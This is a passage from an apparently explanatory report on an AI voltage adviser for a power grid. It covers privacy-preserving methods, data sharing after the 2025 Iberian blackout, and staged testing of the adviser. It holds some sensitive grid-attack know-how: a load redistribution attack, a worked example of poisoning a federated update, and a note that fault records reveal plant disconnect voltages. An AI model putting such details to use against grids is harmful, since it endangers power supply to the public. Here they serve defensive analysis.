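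*Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) guarantees that the released solution satisfies every limit, but requires that at least one solution be permitted under every possible version of the private data. If the secret is which lines are out of service, there must be a plan that works whichever lines are out. A grid with plenty of capacity may have such a plan, but a grid in the middle of a storm probably does not.

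Noise is still unattractive for the voltage adviser, because the operator would deliberately run its grid away from the best settings to hide demand from people who should not have access to the readings anyway. Restricting access is cheaper and does not change any equipment settings. Noise makes more sense for a company that has to publish its results.

### Noise in a trained model

*Privacy-Preserving Convex Optimization* also measures how much accuracy a model loses when developers use noise to protect its training data. The test uses a simple classifier that learns to predict whether a grid can meet a given pattern of demand within its limits. The researchers trained it on 4,500 patterns and set the noise to hide changes of about 1 per cent in the demands.

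On the 24-point grid, with roughly equal numbers of patterns that the grid could and could not meet, the classifier was right 89.4 per cent of the time without privacy protection. Adding noise to the finished classifier cut this to 66.9 per cent, while building the noise into the training kept it as high as 87.3 per cent, a small loss of 2.1 percentage points.

When the grid could meet 94.9 per cent of the patterns in the data, the private classifier scored up to 94.8 per cent, against 96.6 per cent without privacy. But a program that called every pattern safe would score about 95 per cent on such data and miss every dangerous one. A buyer of a privately trained model should therefore ask how many dangerous cases it misses, since overall accuracy can hide the damage done by the noise.

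### Noise between control rooms

Neighbouring operators can calculate a joint dispatch without pooling their data. Each solves the problem for its own zone, sends its neighbours the voltage angles it expects at the boundary (the timing differences that determine power flows), and repeats this until the angles match. An eavesdropper could infer private data from these messages, so Singh, Mohapatra and Singh, in *Differentially Private Distributed OPF via ADMM*, add Laplace noise to the messages in every round.

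They ran the calculation many times on a standard grid with 14 connection points and measured the range that covered the middle 95 per cent of results. The widest range for any voltage was 1.4 per cent of its nominal value at ε = 0.5 and 10.6 per cent at ε = 0.05. On the invented operator's 230 kV substation, a range of 10.6 per cent would be about 24 kV, which is wider than the whole permitted band. The stricter setting also slowed the calculation on a grid with 118 connection points, from an average of 28 seconds to 64, though both times would fit into the adviser's five minutes.

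The researchers recommend strong privacy and wide operating ranges for critical infrastructure, and weaker privacy where economic efficiency matters most. This seems backwards for control, because a grid that is short of capacity has the least room for a wide operating range. They also suggest an ε of 10 or more for connection points with generators, which would protect very little. The method also appears to set the noise as if each round were the only one, although a listener who records every round learns more.

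### Synthetic grids

If the vendor does only the early training, on artificial grids, that training will be more useful the more closely those grids resemble the real one. Differential privacy offers a way to derive a realistic artificial grid from a real one.

Wu and Dvorkin's 2025 method does this for demand by first adding Laplace noise to the demand at every connection point. The grid may be unable to supply the noisy demands, so the software then adjusts them until it can calculate a dispatch that costs about as much as the real one. The software uses only a noisy figure for the real cost, so the adjustment reveals nothing further. The noisy demands and the noisy cost each use half of ε.

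Synthetic data that protects customers' privacy can still help someone attack the grid. In a load redistribution attack, an intruder falsifies demand readings while keeping their total unchanged, so that the control centre runs the grid expensively or overloads a line. The intruder needs to know roughly what the real demands are, and can learn this from a good synthetic dataset. In Wu and Dvorkin's simulations, attacks planned with synthetic demands substantially raised the real grid's costs. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the grid except the demands, which is close to the worst case.

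Their remedy is to choose the synthetic demands d̃ that minimise

|C(d̃) − C̃| + β|A(d̃) − C̃| + γ‖d̃ − d̃⁰‖

C(d̃) is the cost of supplying the synthetic demands, C̃ is the noisy estimate of the real cost, A(d̃) is the cost under the worst attack planned with the synthetic data, and d̃⁰ is the list of demands after the first step. The first term keeps the data realistic, the second makes them less useful to an attacker, and the third keeps them close to the noisy originals. Increasing β improves security but makes the data less realistic.

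Synthetic data for studying disturbances are harder to make because they have to reproduce how the grid changes over time. *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2026) generates synthetic models of how a grid's frequency responds to a disturbance. On a test grid with 30 connection points, stricter privacy made the models less accurate, though optimisation recovered much of the lost accuracy. An AI trained on a model that settles too quickly after a disturbance may recommend settings that leave the real grid too little safety margin. Synthetic data are good enough for early training and for comparing vendors, but the operator still has to test the finished adviser on real data from its own grid.

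### Training without pooling the data

The two neighbouring utilities may refuse to hand over their past readings at any level of noise. In federated learning they keep the readings and send only changes to a shared model. One round works as follows:

1. A coordinator, here the vendor, sends the current model to each company.
2. Each company trains its copy for a short time on its own readings.
3. Each company sends back an update, which lists how much the training changed each of the model's internal numbers.
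4. The vendor averages the updates, usually giving more weight to companies with more data, and adds the average to the shared model.

In each round, if company k has nₖ of the n records and its update is Δₖ, the model w becomes w + Σ(nₖ/n)Δₖ. Training may take hundreds of rounds.

An update to a model can reveal the data used to compute it. For example, a model might predict tomorrow's demand from today's demand x by calculating wx + b. If a company trains it on a single record in the usual way, the change in w is proportional to the prediction error times x, and the change in b is proportional to the error alone. If the company sends the vendor changes of 168 units in w and 2 in b, the vendor can divide 168 by 2 to learn that demand was 84 MW. A real update mixes many records, which makes this much harder, but an attacker can search for records that would have produced the same update.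 The finished model can also leak its training data.

Companies can hide their individual updates with secure aggregation. One company adds a large random number to its update and another subtracts the same number from its own, so the vendor can't read either update but still gets the correct total. With only three companies, however, any two that pool their updates can work out the third's. Adding noise to the updates gives a stronger guarantee, but it reduces accuracy more in a small group because there are fewer updates to average out the noise.

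Federated learning can also produce a model that is wrong for one of the companies. Suppose the model has to learn how much the voltage rises when an operator connects a capacitor bank. The transmission operator has 60 substations, where the rise is 5 kV. One neighbour has 30, where it is 4 kV, and the other is a rural utility with 10 substations on long, weak lines, where it is 9 kV. A weighted average gives

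(60 × 5 + 30 × 4 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 5.1 kV

This is nearly right for the largest company but dangerous for the smallest. If a rural substation is at 235 kV, the model predicts that connecting a bank will raise the voltage to 240.1 kV, which is within the permitted band, but the voltage would actually rise to 244 kV, well above the band. (These figures are invented, and a real model would have inputs that help it distinguish the sites.) The rural utility can reduce the error by training its copy further on its own data, but it should then keep that copy private.

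One bad update can corrupt the shared model for every company. If an intruder controlled the rural utility's computer and wanted the shared figure to be 2 kV, they could report −22 kV, since (300 + 120 − 220) / 100 = 2. A person would notice this in a model with one number, but not in a model with a million. The vendor could use the median of the companies' figures instead of the average, which would ignore the −22. It would also ignore the utility's real figure of 9, because data from an unusual grid looks much like an attack. Secure aggregation makes the problem worse, since the vendor can no longer see which company sent what.

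Federated learning therefore works best when many companies have similar equipment, as with forecasting demand or detecting transformer faults. Each company should test every new version of the shared model on its own past emergencies before using it. The companies still have to exchange live outage notices, because even a perfect shared model would not show that a neighbour took a line out of service this morning.

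### Calculating on encrypted data

An ordinary AI model needs readable data, but homomorphic encryption lets the vendor's server calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the operator can read.

The long-established Paillier cryptosystem allows addition in this way. For example, with a key much too small to be secure, 2 can encrypt to 158 and 3 to 28. The server multiplies 158 by 28, divides by 225 and keeps the remainder, 149. The operator decrypts 149 and gets 5, the sum of 2 and 3. The server has added the numbers without learning any of them. It can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, since this amounts to repeated addition.

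That is enough for a simple controller, which multiplies each reading by a fixed number and adds up the results. An AI model is harder to run on encrypted data because it also has steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero. More powerful encryption schemes can handle these steps, usually through approximation or much more calculation. Comparisons are difficult too, so a server that cannot read the voltage cannot easily check whether it exceeds 241.5 kV. The operator has to check the limits after decrypting the answer.

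Whether the method is fast enough depends on the task. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds to encrypt or decrypt a number and 1 millisecond to multiply an encrypted number by a known one, with additions taking almost no time. (These times are invented. Real ones vary widely with the scheme, the key and the processor, so an operator should measure them.)

| Task | Time available | Time needed on one processor |
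|---|---|---|
| Trip command based on one reading | 3 milliseconds | 21 milliseconds |
| Simple voltage controller with four readings | 500 milliseconds | 54 milliseconds |
| Voltage adviser with 6,000 readings, a million multiplications and 125 settings | 145 seconds | 1,061 seconds |

The hosted adviser's five-minute budget leaves 145 seconds for the model after the other steps. Sixteen processors sharing the work equally would need about 66 seconds, but that estimate leaves out the difficult steps. The approach might therefore just be possible for the adviser, but it is not feasible for protection relays.

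This kind of encryption does not protect data from tampering. Anyone with the public key can add 10 to an encrypted voltage without being able to read it, because the scheme is designed to allow calculation on encrypted data. The operator can authenticate the readings it sends, but an ordinary authentication code will not show whether the server calculated the answer correctly. The operator therefore needs to check the recommended settings itself and have a simple fallback if they fail the check.

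A calculation can also produce strange errors when its numbers get too large. In the toy example, the numbers go only from 0 to 14 and then start again, so adding 9 and 8 gives 2. Real keys allow a far larger range, but a badly designed calculation can still exceed it. The vendor's engineers would struggle to diagnose such a fault because they cannot see the inputs or the answer. In an emergency, the operator might have to send them the readable data it had meant to hide.

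### Coordinating with AI data centres

Companies sometimes need only a conclusion drawn from each other's data. *Privacy-Preserving Utilization of Distribution System Flexibility for Enhanced TSO-DSO Interoperability* (2025) discusses arrangements in which a local grid operator tells the transmission operator how much its generators can adjust their output in total. The transmission operator can use that flexibility without receiving a model of the local grid.

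Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, apply a similar idea to large customers. Their scheme deals with data centres that train AI models. These pause from time to time to save their progress at a "checkpoint", and their power use can drop sharply and rebound in less than a second. The grid operator does not want to reveal its network model, and the data-centre company does not want to reveal its workload. They exchange information once in each direction:

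1. The grid operator calculates a set of power plans that its network can carry. Each plan gives the power of every data centre in every quarter-hour of the next day. It sends the company the plans without the network model.
2. The company schedules its computing so that its power use is a weighted average of these plans, slowing down its processors where necessary. It sends back its planned power use, the periods in which checkpoints may occur and the size of each drop.
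3. The grid operator sets its generators and reserves to cope with any checkpoint time in those periods, and with errors in the forecasts for wind and other renewable power.

The second step works because the grid's limits are linear in the simplified equations. If the network can carry 300 MW at one site and 50 MW at another, and can also carry 200 and 100, it can carry the average, 250 and 75. The company can therefore stay within the limits without knowing them.

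Liu and colleagues simulated the scheme on a modified 14-point grid with a 300 MW training centre and two smaller centres that answer users' requests. The scheme used 165 plans and reduced the centres' energy use by 2.6 per cent. They then tried four approaches in 100 random scenarios.

| Approach | Scenarios without power cuts | Average energy not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Full scheme | 100 | 0 MWh |
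| Coordination that assumes fixed checkpoint times | 11 | 8.8 MWh |
| Coordination that ignores checkpoints | 92 | 0.4 MWh |
| No coordination | 0 | 145 MWh |

Assuming the wrong checkpoint times was worse than ignoring checkpoints, because the grid operator put its reserves in the wrong place. Vague information with its uncertainty stated can therefore be safer than precise information that is wrong, and it also reveals less about the company's schedule.

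The benefit was smaller on a modified model of New York's grid, which had plenty of spare capacity. None of the four approaches led to power cuts there. The full scheme wasted an average of 8 MWh of renewable energy, compared with 431 MWh without coordination. But the version with fixed checkpoint times wasted 4 MWh and cost about 2 per cent less on average.

These are simulations by the scheme's designers, and they leave out some important risks. The simplified equations ignore voltage, so a plan that passes could still push a substation's voltage outside its allowed band. The quarter-hour steps are too long to show what happens during a drop that takes less than a second. The scheme also depends on the company following its plan, so the grid operator would have to compare the plan with meter readings.

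The researchers also do not measure how much privacy the scheme provides. Each plan is at the limit of what the network can carry, so a company that collected 165 of them every day could gradually learn where and when the grid is weak. The grid operator could reduce this risk by sending fewer plans, but the data centres would then have less freedom.

### Which method suits which task

The voltage adviser's vendor could sensibly do the early training on synthetic grids, with the rest done on the operator's own server. The operator could also agree with its neighbours on limits for the power crossing each boundary. Live readings and outage notices should stay exact and go only to those who need them. Federated learning might be worth trying for demand forecasts, where a mistake is less urgent.

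| Method | Task it suits | What it protects | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to released figures | Occasional statistics for researchers or the public | One customer's data, up to a stated difference | Figures contradict one another, or lines overload if someone uses them for live control |
| Noise built into optimal power flow | Publishing costs or settings | Customers' demands | Costs rise, settings sometimes break a limit, or the software finds no solution |
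| Synthetic grid data | Early training, research and comparing vendors | Real demands and equipment data | The AI does well on the synthetic grid and badly on the real one |
| Federated learning | Forecasting and fault detection across many similar sites | Raw records, though updates can leak some of them | Average accuracy is good but one site has large errors, or accuracy drops suddenly after a round |
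| Homomorphic encryption | Slow, simple calculations on another company's server | Readings and answers, from the server's owner | Answers arrive late or make no sense after decryption |
| Exchanging permitted plans or ranges | Planning with neighbours and large customers | The network model and the customer's workload | Metered power departs from the plan, or the grid comes under strain although everyone follows it |

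## Sharing data for monitoring and accident investigation

Control rooms and accident investigators need exact readings from other companies, so they cannot use data that has had noise added or that no recipient can decrypt. In the case of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, some of these readings arrived late and others were never recorded. The investigators did not list any AI system among the causes, so the case only illustrates problems with access to data.

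### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Many generators hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the alternating flow that affects voltage but does no useful work. When the voltage rose too far, protective devices disconnected some generators. Those generators stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Three bursts of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds.

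EU law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this size. ENTSO-E set one up on 12 May, led by engineers from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies unaffected by the blackout. Much of the data the panel needed belonged to generating companies and to distributors, which run the local networks.

On 28 May, ENTSO-E asked Spain's energy minister for help. Its letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), says that distributors and generators were reluctant to share data and said they were legally bound by confidentiality requirements. ENTSO-E warned of possible delays and promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use them only for this investigation. The letter does not identify the companies or the laws, and ENTSO-E was relying on an account from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator. Red Eléctrica and the generators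 were blaming each other for the blackout. The letter is therefore good evidence that companies cited confidentiality, but not that the law prevented them from sharing data.

ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reports that every party had supplied some data on the blackout by 15 July. In an August update, ENTSO-E said that difficulty getting good data from several distributors and generating companies had delayed the original schedule. The panel still published its factual report on 3 October, before the legal deadline, but the report lacked some Spanish data.

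The final report, of March 2026, gives a different reason for the remaining gaps. The panel could not establish why some generators had disconnected before the blackout because it had no fault records, which are high-speed recordings of what a device measured and did during a disturbance. The owners all said that they had none, according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Secrecy therefore explains the reported reluctance and perhaps some of the delay, but promising confidentiality cannot supply records that were never made. One engineer, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026), said that the panel had used simulations where data did not exist or where companies had withheld or not shared them, but he did not say which gaps had which cause.

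The panel also struggled to put events in order, because some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough. Suppose plant A disconnects at 17.10 seconds past the minute and plant B at 17.25, but A's clock is 0.30 seconds fast. The records then show B disconnecting first, and investigators may conclude that B's failure caused A's.

The companies involved produced or paid for analyses that used their own data. Red Eléctrica (2025) relied on its own "black box" and the data others had supplied by June. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren used unpublished data from Endesa and Iberdrola, two of the largest generating companies, in a report written for them. An outsider cannot easily check one account against the other. A Spanish government committee asked 67 parties for permission to publish what they had sent it. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first and 57 gave no express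 consent, according to the committee's report, published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. Most had answered the committee's requests, so they were more willing to share information with investigators than with the public.

### What neighbours need to see

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people, and poor visibility across the boundary between two grid monitors' areas contributed to it. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for monitoring the part of Ohio where the failures began. According to the US-Canadian task force that investigated, a 345 kV line in southern Ohio failed at 14:02. PJM monitored that area, and no automatic link carried the line's status to MISO. MISO's state estimator kept treating the line as in service and could not find a solution that matched the readings. Staff confirmed that the line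 was out by phoning PJM almost an hour and a half after it failed. MISO's automatic studies were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

Other causes were that an analyst had forgotten to switch the state estimator's automatic schedule back on and that the alarm software had failed at the utility whose lines were tripping. The line's status went unshared because the companies had never set up the link, not because anyone had kept it secret.

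To act safely, a control room needs to know a few things about the grid next door:

- which lines and switches near the boundary are in service, now and in the coming days;
- live voltages there, and the power crossing the boundary;
- how much generation could disconnect at once, and at what voltage;
- what the neighbour intends to do about a shared problem.

Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores por posibles infracciones durante el apagón* (2026) reports that investigators of the Iberian blackout lacked precise information on the voltages at which generators were set to disconnect, and that many plants disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. An AI adviser that assumed that plants stay connected up to that limit would overestimate how far the voltage could safely rise.

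A control room does not need its neighbour's whole network model. For example, a transmission operator could simulate the loss of each line in the neighbouring network and ask for live data only on those that change one of its own voltages by more than 1 kV. If 35 of 400 lines meet that threshold, the neighbour does not have to share live data on the other 365. EU rules similarly require transmission operators to monitor an "observability area" that includes the relevant parts of neighbouring and local networks.

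Local networks matter more as households install solar panels. The Iberian panel found that some disconnections happened in places the transmission operator could not fully observe. Its evidence that household-sized generators had disconnected included a report from a manufacturer of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid.

### Why AI needs rare fault records

Nearly all of the voltage adviser's training archive shows a grid working normally, so a model can learn from it how to save energy during normal operation but very little about emergencies. According to ENTSO-E, cascading voltage increases had never been linked to a blackout in the European power system before April 2025. An AI trained on every earlier European blackout would therefore have had no example of this kind of blackout.

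A few records are not much use for testing either. Suppose an operator tests the adviser on three recordings of dangerous overvoltage. An adviser that fails half the time would still pass all three tests one time in eight. If 20 companies pooled three recordings each, an adviser that failed just 5 per cent of the time would pass all 60 tests less than one time in 20. This calculation assumes that the recordings are of separate events, and 20 recordings of the same storm would count for much less. The operator also can't fairly test the adviser on recordings used to train it, so a company with three may have only one left for testing.

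When companies don't share their records, a company can learn what another already knows only by having an accident of its own. Nobody can match up recordings from both ends of a shared line. Federated learning would help with training, but testers and investigators need to examine the recordings themselves.

Pooled recordings of voltage spikes are of little use without the equipment settings and network layout at the time, which are among the most sensitive data a company has. The pool would also contain more data from well-instrumented plants than from plants like those in Spain that had no fault records, so an AI could perform well on the pooled data but badly on the equipment most likely to behave unexpectedly.

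### An agreement written before the accident

The emergency release rule covers the hours when a grid is in trouble. To share data in the months afterwards, the operator needs an agreement with its neighbours and the generating companies, signed before any party has a reason to withhold data.

The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute, recommends binding duties to record disturbances, immediate access for investigators and a right to ask for more data later. It also recommends secure storage and penalties for unauthorised disclosure. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both have an interest in its advice that investigations should avoid blame and should not be led by transmission operators involved in the blackout. The advice on recording is sound regardless of who funded it. The table applies some of these recommendations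 to the invented operator.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Data fields | Voltages, currents and switch changes; settings of protective devices that operated; alarms; the adviser's recommendations and what staff did with them |
| Recording | Starts automatically when voltage leaves the permitted band; covers the minute before; never overwrites itself during a long disturbance |
| Time stamps | Universal time, accurate to a millisecond, with a note of when the clock was last synchronised |
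| Recipients | Everything to named investigators; boundary data to neighbours; a reduced copy to AI developers |
| Deadlines | Preserve everything at once; boundary data within 24 hours; the rest within ten days |
| Permitted uses | Investigation and prevention; AI training and testing on the reduced copy only; no use in trading |
| Deletion | Neighbours after 90 days; investigators after the final report and any legal case |
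| Legal protection | No breach of contract for sharing under the agreement; limits on use against the company that disclosed |

The data fields include the adviser's output because investigators need to know what the operator's software was recommending. EPRI notes that the reports it reviewed on the Iberian blackout did not document which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

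Permission to train AI on shared data has to be explicit. ENTSO-E promised to use the Spanish data solely to investigate the blackout, which on a plain reading rules out training a model on them. The promise was a reasonable way to get data quickly from reluctant companies, but it may keep the best recordings of a new kind of blackout from developers. The reduced copy in the table would leave out company names, locations and any network details that the test does not need. Developers should receive only data that the companies could accept staying in a trained model permanently.

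The deletion date has to allow for slow investigations. The final report on the Iberian blackout took almost eleven months, and Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, doesn't expect to close about fifty sanction cases until March 2027, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

Legal protection is the hardest term to write because a contract between companies cannot bind a regulator or a court. The Spanish committee worked in confidence, but its report says that it could still pass information to authorities that can impose penalties, provided it respected the right against self-incrimination. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists three CNMC employees among the panel members. Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre 20 expedients sancionadors a diverses empreses* (2026) reports that the CNMC opened 20 sanction cases in April 2026 against companies including Red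 Eléctrica, Iberdrola and Endesa. The CNMC had run its own inquiries, and there is no public evidence that it used the panel's data. Still, a company lawyer in May 2025 could reasonably have worried that it would, and only legislation can remove that worry.

### Existing schemes

In North America, NERC's standard PRC-002 requires companies to record disturbances at selected points on the high-voltage grid, with clocks accurate to within two milliseconds. Owners must keep each recording retrievable for ten days and supply it within 30 days of a request. A newer standard, PRC-028, sets similar duties for solar, wind and battery plants. These rules address the main gap in Spain, where the recordings did not exist, but they don't protect an owner whose recording shows a violation.

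Aviation makes data recording compulsory and encourages candid reporting by protecting people who report. Airliners must carry flight recorders even if the airline is concerned about legal risk. Pilots, controllers and others can voluntarily report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by the US space agency NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and other conditions are met.

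| Scheme | Must companies record? | Must they share? | Protection for those who share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU blackout investigation | Under separate rules | Transmission operators report; others supply data through them | Promise of confidentiality; national authorities can still pursue liability |
| NERC PRC-002 | Yes, at selected points | Yes, on request | No immunity |
| US aviation | Yes, flight recorders | Recorders yes, near-miss reports no | Strong for near-miss reports, weaker after an accident |

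Electricity could copy this separation. Compulsory recorders would address cases like the Spanish plants that had no recordings, but a company reluctant to explain its mistakes may also need immunity. An electricity scheme would have to publish less than NASA does, because a detailed account of how a grid nearly collapsed could help someone make it collapse, whereas a pilot's account of a confused landing poses little danger.

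### The case against wider sharing

Companies have good reason to fear liability. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC classed three of its cases as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first proposed fines are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000. If a recording can be used to convict its owner and there is no penalty for not having one, a cautious lawyer might advise against recording. There is no evidence that any Spanish company reasoned this way, but the rules should not reward companies for failing to record.

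One option is to penalise companies for missing recordings and protect what they tell safety investigators. Customers who lost money in a blackout might object that this shields the companies responsible. The protection should therefore cover only the disclosure, so that a regulator can still use its own powers to obtain the original recordings. Officials on the investigation panel should not work on sanction cases arising from the same accident, because they would know from the protected disclosure where to look.

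A shared collection would also be a larger target for attackers. Fault records with equipment settings show at what voltage each plant disconnects, which is what someone would need to know to start a cascade. Suppose five recipients each have a 1 per cent chance of a leak in any year and keep the records for two years. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent. If three of the five delete their copies after 90 days, it falls to just under 5 per cent. (These figures are invented, and a central store that many people can log in to might do worse.)

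The companies can reduce this risk further by leaving the recordings with their owners. On the day of an accident, each owner would send investigators a list of its recordings and a short code calculated from each file. The codes reveal nothing useful about the voltages, but if anyone later altered a file, its code would no longer match. Investigators would request only the files they need. This approach relies on owners to keep the files safe and hand them over, so the duty to preserve them still needs legal force.

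The operator can test these arrangements on small disturbances. Every few months it could choose a minor fault near the boundary, request the recordings under the agreement and check what arrives. This could reveal that a plant's recorder has been off since the spring, or that its clock is 300 milliseconds fast, so the plant can fix the problem before anyone needs its data to explain a blackout.

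## Testing and proving an AI system before it is used

Before relying on an AI system, an operator can test it on recordings of past disturbances to see how it would have behaved in an emergency. The operator can also use simulations, trials on real equipment and, for some models, mathematical proof. Each method leaves gaps. For example, a long trial without failures may include hardly any emergencies, and a proof covers only the inputs and limits that someone specified.

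### The order of testing

CISA and its partners advise operators to start on equipment built for testing, where rough simulations allow many quick attempts. The AI then moves to more realistic systems that control nothing live, including some with real hardware, and reaches live equipment only after it has done well there. For the voltage adviser, the stages might look like this. (The thresholds are invented.)

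| Stage | What the operator does | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted use | Writes down what the adviser may do, in which conditions, and what counts as a failure | Control-room staff, engineers and the vendor agree, and every limit has a test |
| 2. Past data | Runs the adviser on a year of readings that the vendor has never seen | Fewer voltage excursions than staff achieved, and no dangerous recommendation |
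| 3. Simulated faults | Runs it on 30,000 simulated disturbances | No dangerous recommendation, from a simulator that reproduces recorded faults to within 1 kV |
| 4. Hardware in the loop | Connects real control equipment to a simulated grid | Advice arrives on time and stops when data are old or missing |
| 5. Shadow operation | Runs it on live data and records its advice without acting on it | No dangerous recommendation over an agreed period that includes real disturbances |

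The first stage is to define when the adviser may give advice and what counts as a failure, which needs no computer. For example, the operator might permit advice only while demand is between 60 and 100 per cent of the record peak, no more than two lines are out of service, and the readings are less than a minute old. Outside those limits, the adviser must give no advice and leave voltage to the automatic controllers in the substations. A recommendation is a failure if it would push any substation outside the voltage band, or leave one outside when another permitted setting would have brought it back. The operator should fix this definition before testing starts, because otherwise the vendor can find a reason not to count each bad recommendation.

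For the second stage, the operator sets aside data that the developers never use. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by an IEEE working group of protection engineers, explains that this rule has to be strict because if developers change the model after seeing the test results, the test data have become part of the training and the next score will be too high. Keeping the data confidential makes the test more reliable, because a vendor that has never received last year's readings cannot tune its model to them.

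The operator should hold back whole months and whole storms for testing. If it picked single records at random, the readings from 14:00 might go into the training data and those from 14:05 into the test data, and a model could score well just by memorizing the earlier ones.

CISA and its partners also recommend comparing the number of false alarms with how often the real event occurs. Suppose the adviser warns of dangerous excursions as well, and gives a false warning in 0.1 per cent of its 105,000 runs a year. With 105 false warnings and 50 real excursions a year, about two warnings in three would be false, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

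Testing uses the archive and the full network model. The agencies warn against exposing production data in test environments, so the test server needs as much protection as the live one.

Real faults are too rare to provide all the tests. PSRC reports that China's State Grid had around 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 km of high-voltage line, or about one for every 310 km. At that rate, a company with 3,100 km of line would record about ten a year, in different places and of different kinds. Simulated faults have to supply the rest of the tests, though the PSRC engineers question how closely they resemble real ones. The engineers also observe that conventional relays fail predictably, while learned models tend to do badly on patterns missing from their training data. The operator can check its simulator by replaying recorded faults and comparing the simulated voltages with the recorded ones.

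PSRC also recommends testing at least two critical scenarios with real data. Two is a very low minimum, since even three recordings of overvoltage would prove little.

In the fourth stage, real remote terminal units and SCADA software exchange messages with a computer that imitates the grid. This can reveal a controller that treats "connect" as "disconnect", which a simulation of the grid alone would miss. Engineers can also cut the data link, repeat old readings or send a reading of 2,300 kV instead of 230 kV, and check that the AI stops giving advice. CISA and its partners suggest using software copies of controllers to save time when a test does not need to model physical effects.

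Shadow operation then exposes the adviser to faulty sensors and unannounced maintenance that nobody thought to simulate. But the grid responds to what the staff do, not to what the adviser recommends. If the adviser recommends disconnecting a capacitor bank and staff leave it connected, nobody can measure what the voltage would have been. Engineers have to calculate it, probably with the same network model that the adviser uses. Shadow operation could also fail to reveal that the adviser would switch the same bank on and off every five minutes, because the adviser's recommendations never affect the next readings.

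### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the adviser fails with an unknown probability p each time, independently of every other time. The chance that it gets through n recommendations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs 30,000 recommendations without a failure. At one every five minutes, or 288 a day, that takes 104 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 recommendations, or 165 days.

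An adviser has to be much better than the target to pass this test reliably. One that just meets the target, failing once in 10,000 times, has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it must fail only about once in 285,000 times.

The target is also modest, since it allows a bad recommendation every 35 days. PSRC similarly points out that if companies across a major grid installed an AI protection scheme that worked 99.9 per cent of the time, there would be dozens of wrong or missing operations every day. Existing relays are far more reliable.

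The calculation assumes that recommendations are independent, but consecutive decisions on a grid are not. Demand and switch positions usually change little in five minutes, so an adviser that was right at 14:00 will almost certainly be right at 14:05, and the second success adds very little evidence. Suppose conditions change enough to count as a new test only once every six hours. In 104 days the operator then has 416 tests instead of 30,000. The upper bound on the chance of a failure in any six-hour period is 3/416, or 0.7 per cent, so up to about ten periods a year could contain a failure. Collecting 30,000 such tests would take more than 20 years.

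Quiet days also provide little evidence about how the adviser handles emergencies. At 50 dangerous excursions a year, a 104-day trial contains about 14. Even if the adviser handles all of them correctly, its failure rate in excursions could be as high as 19 per cent. (The 3/n estimate of 21 per cent is slightly too high for so few cases.) The earlier comparison of two advisers assumed that the on-site model misses 4 excursions in 1,000. Showing a rate that low would require about 750 excursions without a miss, which would take 15 years.

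The operator should therefore require shadow operation to last a minimum number of days and to include specified events, such as a summer peak and the loss of a major line. Simulation has to cover the events that did not happen during shadow operation. If the adviser passes 30,000 independently chosen simulated faults, the 3/n rule applies, but only to the kinds of fault that the simulator produces.

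If the vendor retrains the model every three months, no version will complete a 104-day trial. The operator can rerun the first four stages on each new version and follow them with a shorter shadow run, but it cannot simply add the old version's clean record to the new one's.

### Proving a limit for every input

Tests try some of the possible inputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. A tiny neural network is enough to show how it works. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

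y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose y must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method calculates the range of each step in turn. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 1 + 1 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit. The true maximum is 1, because one difference is always the negative of the other, so the two ReLUs cannot both be positive. The method does not account for this because it calculates the range of each ReLU separately.

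One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. This proves the limit, but each ReLU that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion.

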